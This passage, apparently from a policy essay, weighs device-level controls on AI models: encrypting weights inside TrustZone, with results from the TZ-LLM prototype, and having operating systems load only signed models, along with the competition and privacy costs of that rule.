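A developer could extend this control to a model on the user's device by encrypting its weights. A server would send the decryption key to the device's protected area only after the device proved that it was running approved software. If the key expired, the device would have to repeat the proof.

Some developers already use a weaker form of protection. Apple's tools, for example, have supported encrypted models in apps since 2020. But *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that most mobile apps leave their models unprotected, and that the others encrypt only the stored files. An attacker who controls the operating system can still copy the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs.

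Wang and colleagues built a prototype that protects a model's weights while they are in use. It runs the model in TrustZone, the protected area in most phone processors, but this is difficult to do.

The first difficulty is memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight needs 8 gigabytes, too much for a phone to reserve permanently. Clearing enough protected memory and then loading and decrypting the model could delay the first word of an answer by 11.6 seconds. The prototype hides much of this delay by loading later parts of the model while it computes with earlier ones.

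The other difficulty is that the neural processor, the part of a phone's chip that speeds up AI calculations, normally sits outside the protected area. At startup, the phone assigns it to the ordinary operating system, where camera and photo apps also need it. Without the neural processor, the test device took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt. The prototype lets the protected area temporarily use the neural processor through an additional driver of about 1,000 lines of code.

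The prototype took 5 to 28 percent longer on average to begin an answer than similar software outside the protected area, depending on the model and test, and was 1 to 5 percent slower at writing the rest. These results suggest that phones could run protected models at a reasonable speed, but the researchers tested the prototype on a hobbyist circuit board. They also excluded physical attacks on memory, which TrustZone does not encrypt.

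Since 2020, Apple's iPhone chips have had a secure mode that brings the neural processor inside the protected boundary for one task, analyzing faces for Face ID. The hardware can therefore switch between ordinary and protected work, though a face-recognition model is far smaller than a language model.

On PCs, a TPM does not supervise the neural processor or the GPU, and SGX protected only code on the main processor, so bringing a laptop's neural processor inside a protected boundary would need different hardware support. Even if that hardware could block models from using the neural processor, owners could still run them on the main processor or the GPU. On Wang and colleagues' test board, the neural processor processed prompts 12.5 times faster than the main processor but generated answers only 1.3 times faster. Blocking it would therefore make long prompts very slow to process.

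Encryption could help a company offer a closed model on phones without revealing its weights, and could let the company withdraw access later by refusing to renew the key. But an attacker would need to extract the weights from only one phone. Anyone could then copy them, and revoking that phone's key would not disable the copies.

Encrypting weights cannot control the use of open-weight models, because people can already download the unencrypted weights. A developer could encrypt a new copy, but anyone who wanted to avoid the control would use the unencrypted one.

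### Operating systems that refuse unapproved models

A government could instead require operating systems to load only models with an approved signature. Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and iOS can all run apps that load weights a user has downloaded. Some developers sign their models so that users can detect tampering, but this doesn't stop a device from running unsigned models.

Such a rule would be difficult to enforce because weights are numbers in a file. An owner could rename the file, split it up or store it in a different format. The program that runs the model performs ordinary multiplications, as games and photo editors do. To enforce the rule reliably, the operating system would have to control every program that could read the weights, including programs the owner wrote.

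Apple could come close on the iPhone, because it already reviews apps and could require them to accept only listed models. On PCs, the same control would mean that people could no longer write and run programs without permission. It would also have to stop owners from installing another operating system, which most PCs and Macs allow.

Supporters could reasonably point out that billions of people already accept locked phones, partly because app review protects them from malicious software. The rule could cover only models above a certain capability, and the device could check signatures against a stored list without reporting what its owner runs. This check would also protect users from secretly altered models.

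The harm to competition would still be serious. Apple, Google and Microsoft control the main operating systems and develop their own AI models, so they would be deciding which of their rivals' models could run. Anderson warned in 2003 that whoever controls the approval system gains enormous power. An independent body could make the decisions instead, but it would have a lot to review. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 2 million of them, and changing even one weight invalidates a model's signature. Small developers and researchers who adapt models would need either approval for each new version or an exemption that others could exploit.

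Privacy would depend on how strictly the government enforced the rule. A list stored on the device reveals nothing about its owner, but it cannot show whether the owner has disabled the check. Detecting that would require regular attestation reports from people's computers. Even a record of which language models people use could be sensitive, because they use them to draft private letters and ask about their health.

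These drawbacks might be acceptable if the rule prevented serious harm, but the people it was most meant to stop could keep using an old PC. App-store rules would be much less burdensome and could still make casual misuse harder. Apple and Google have already removed apps that make fake nude images, and they could also reject apps that offer models built for fraud. This would keep such tools out of the stores where most people get their apps, though a determined criminal could still run them on a gaming PC.
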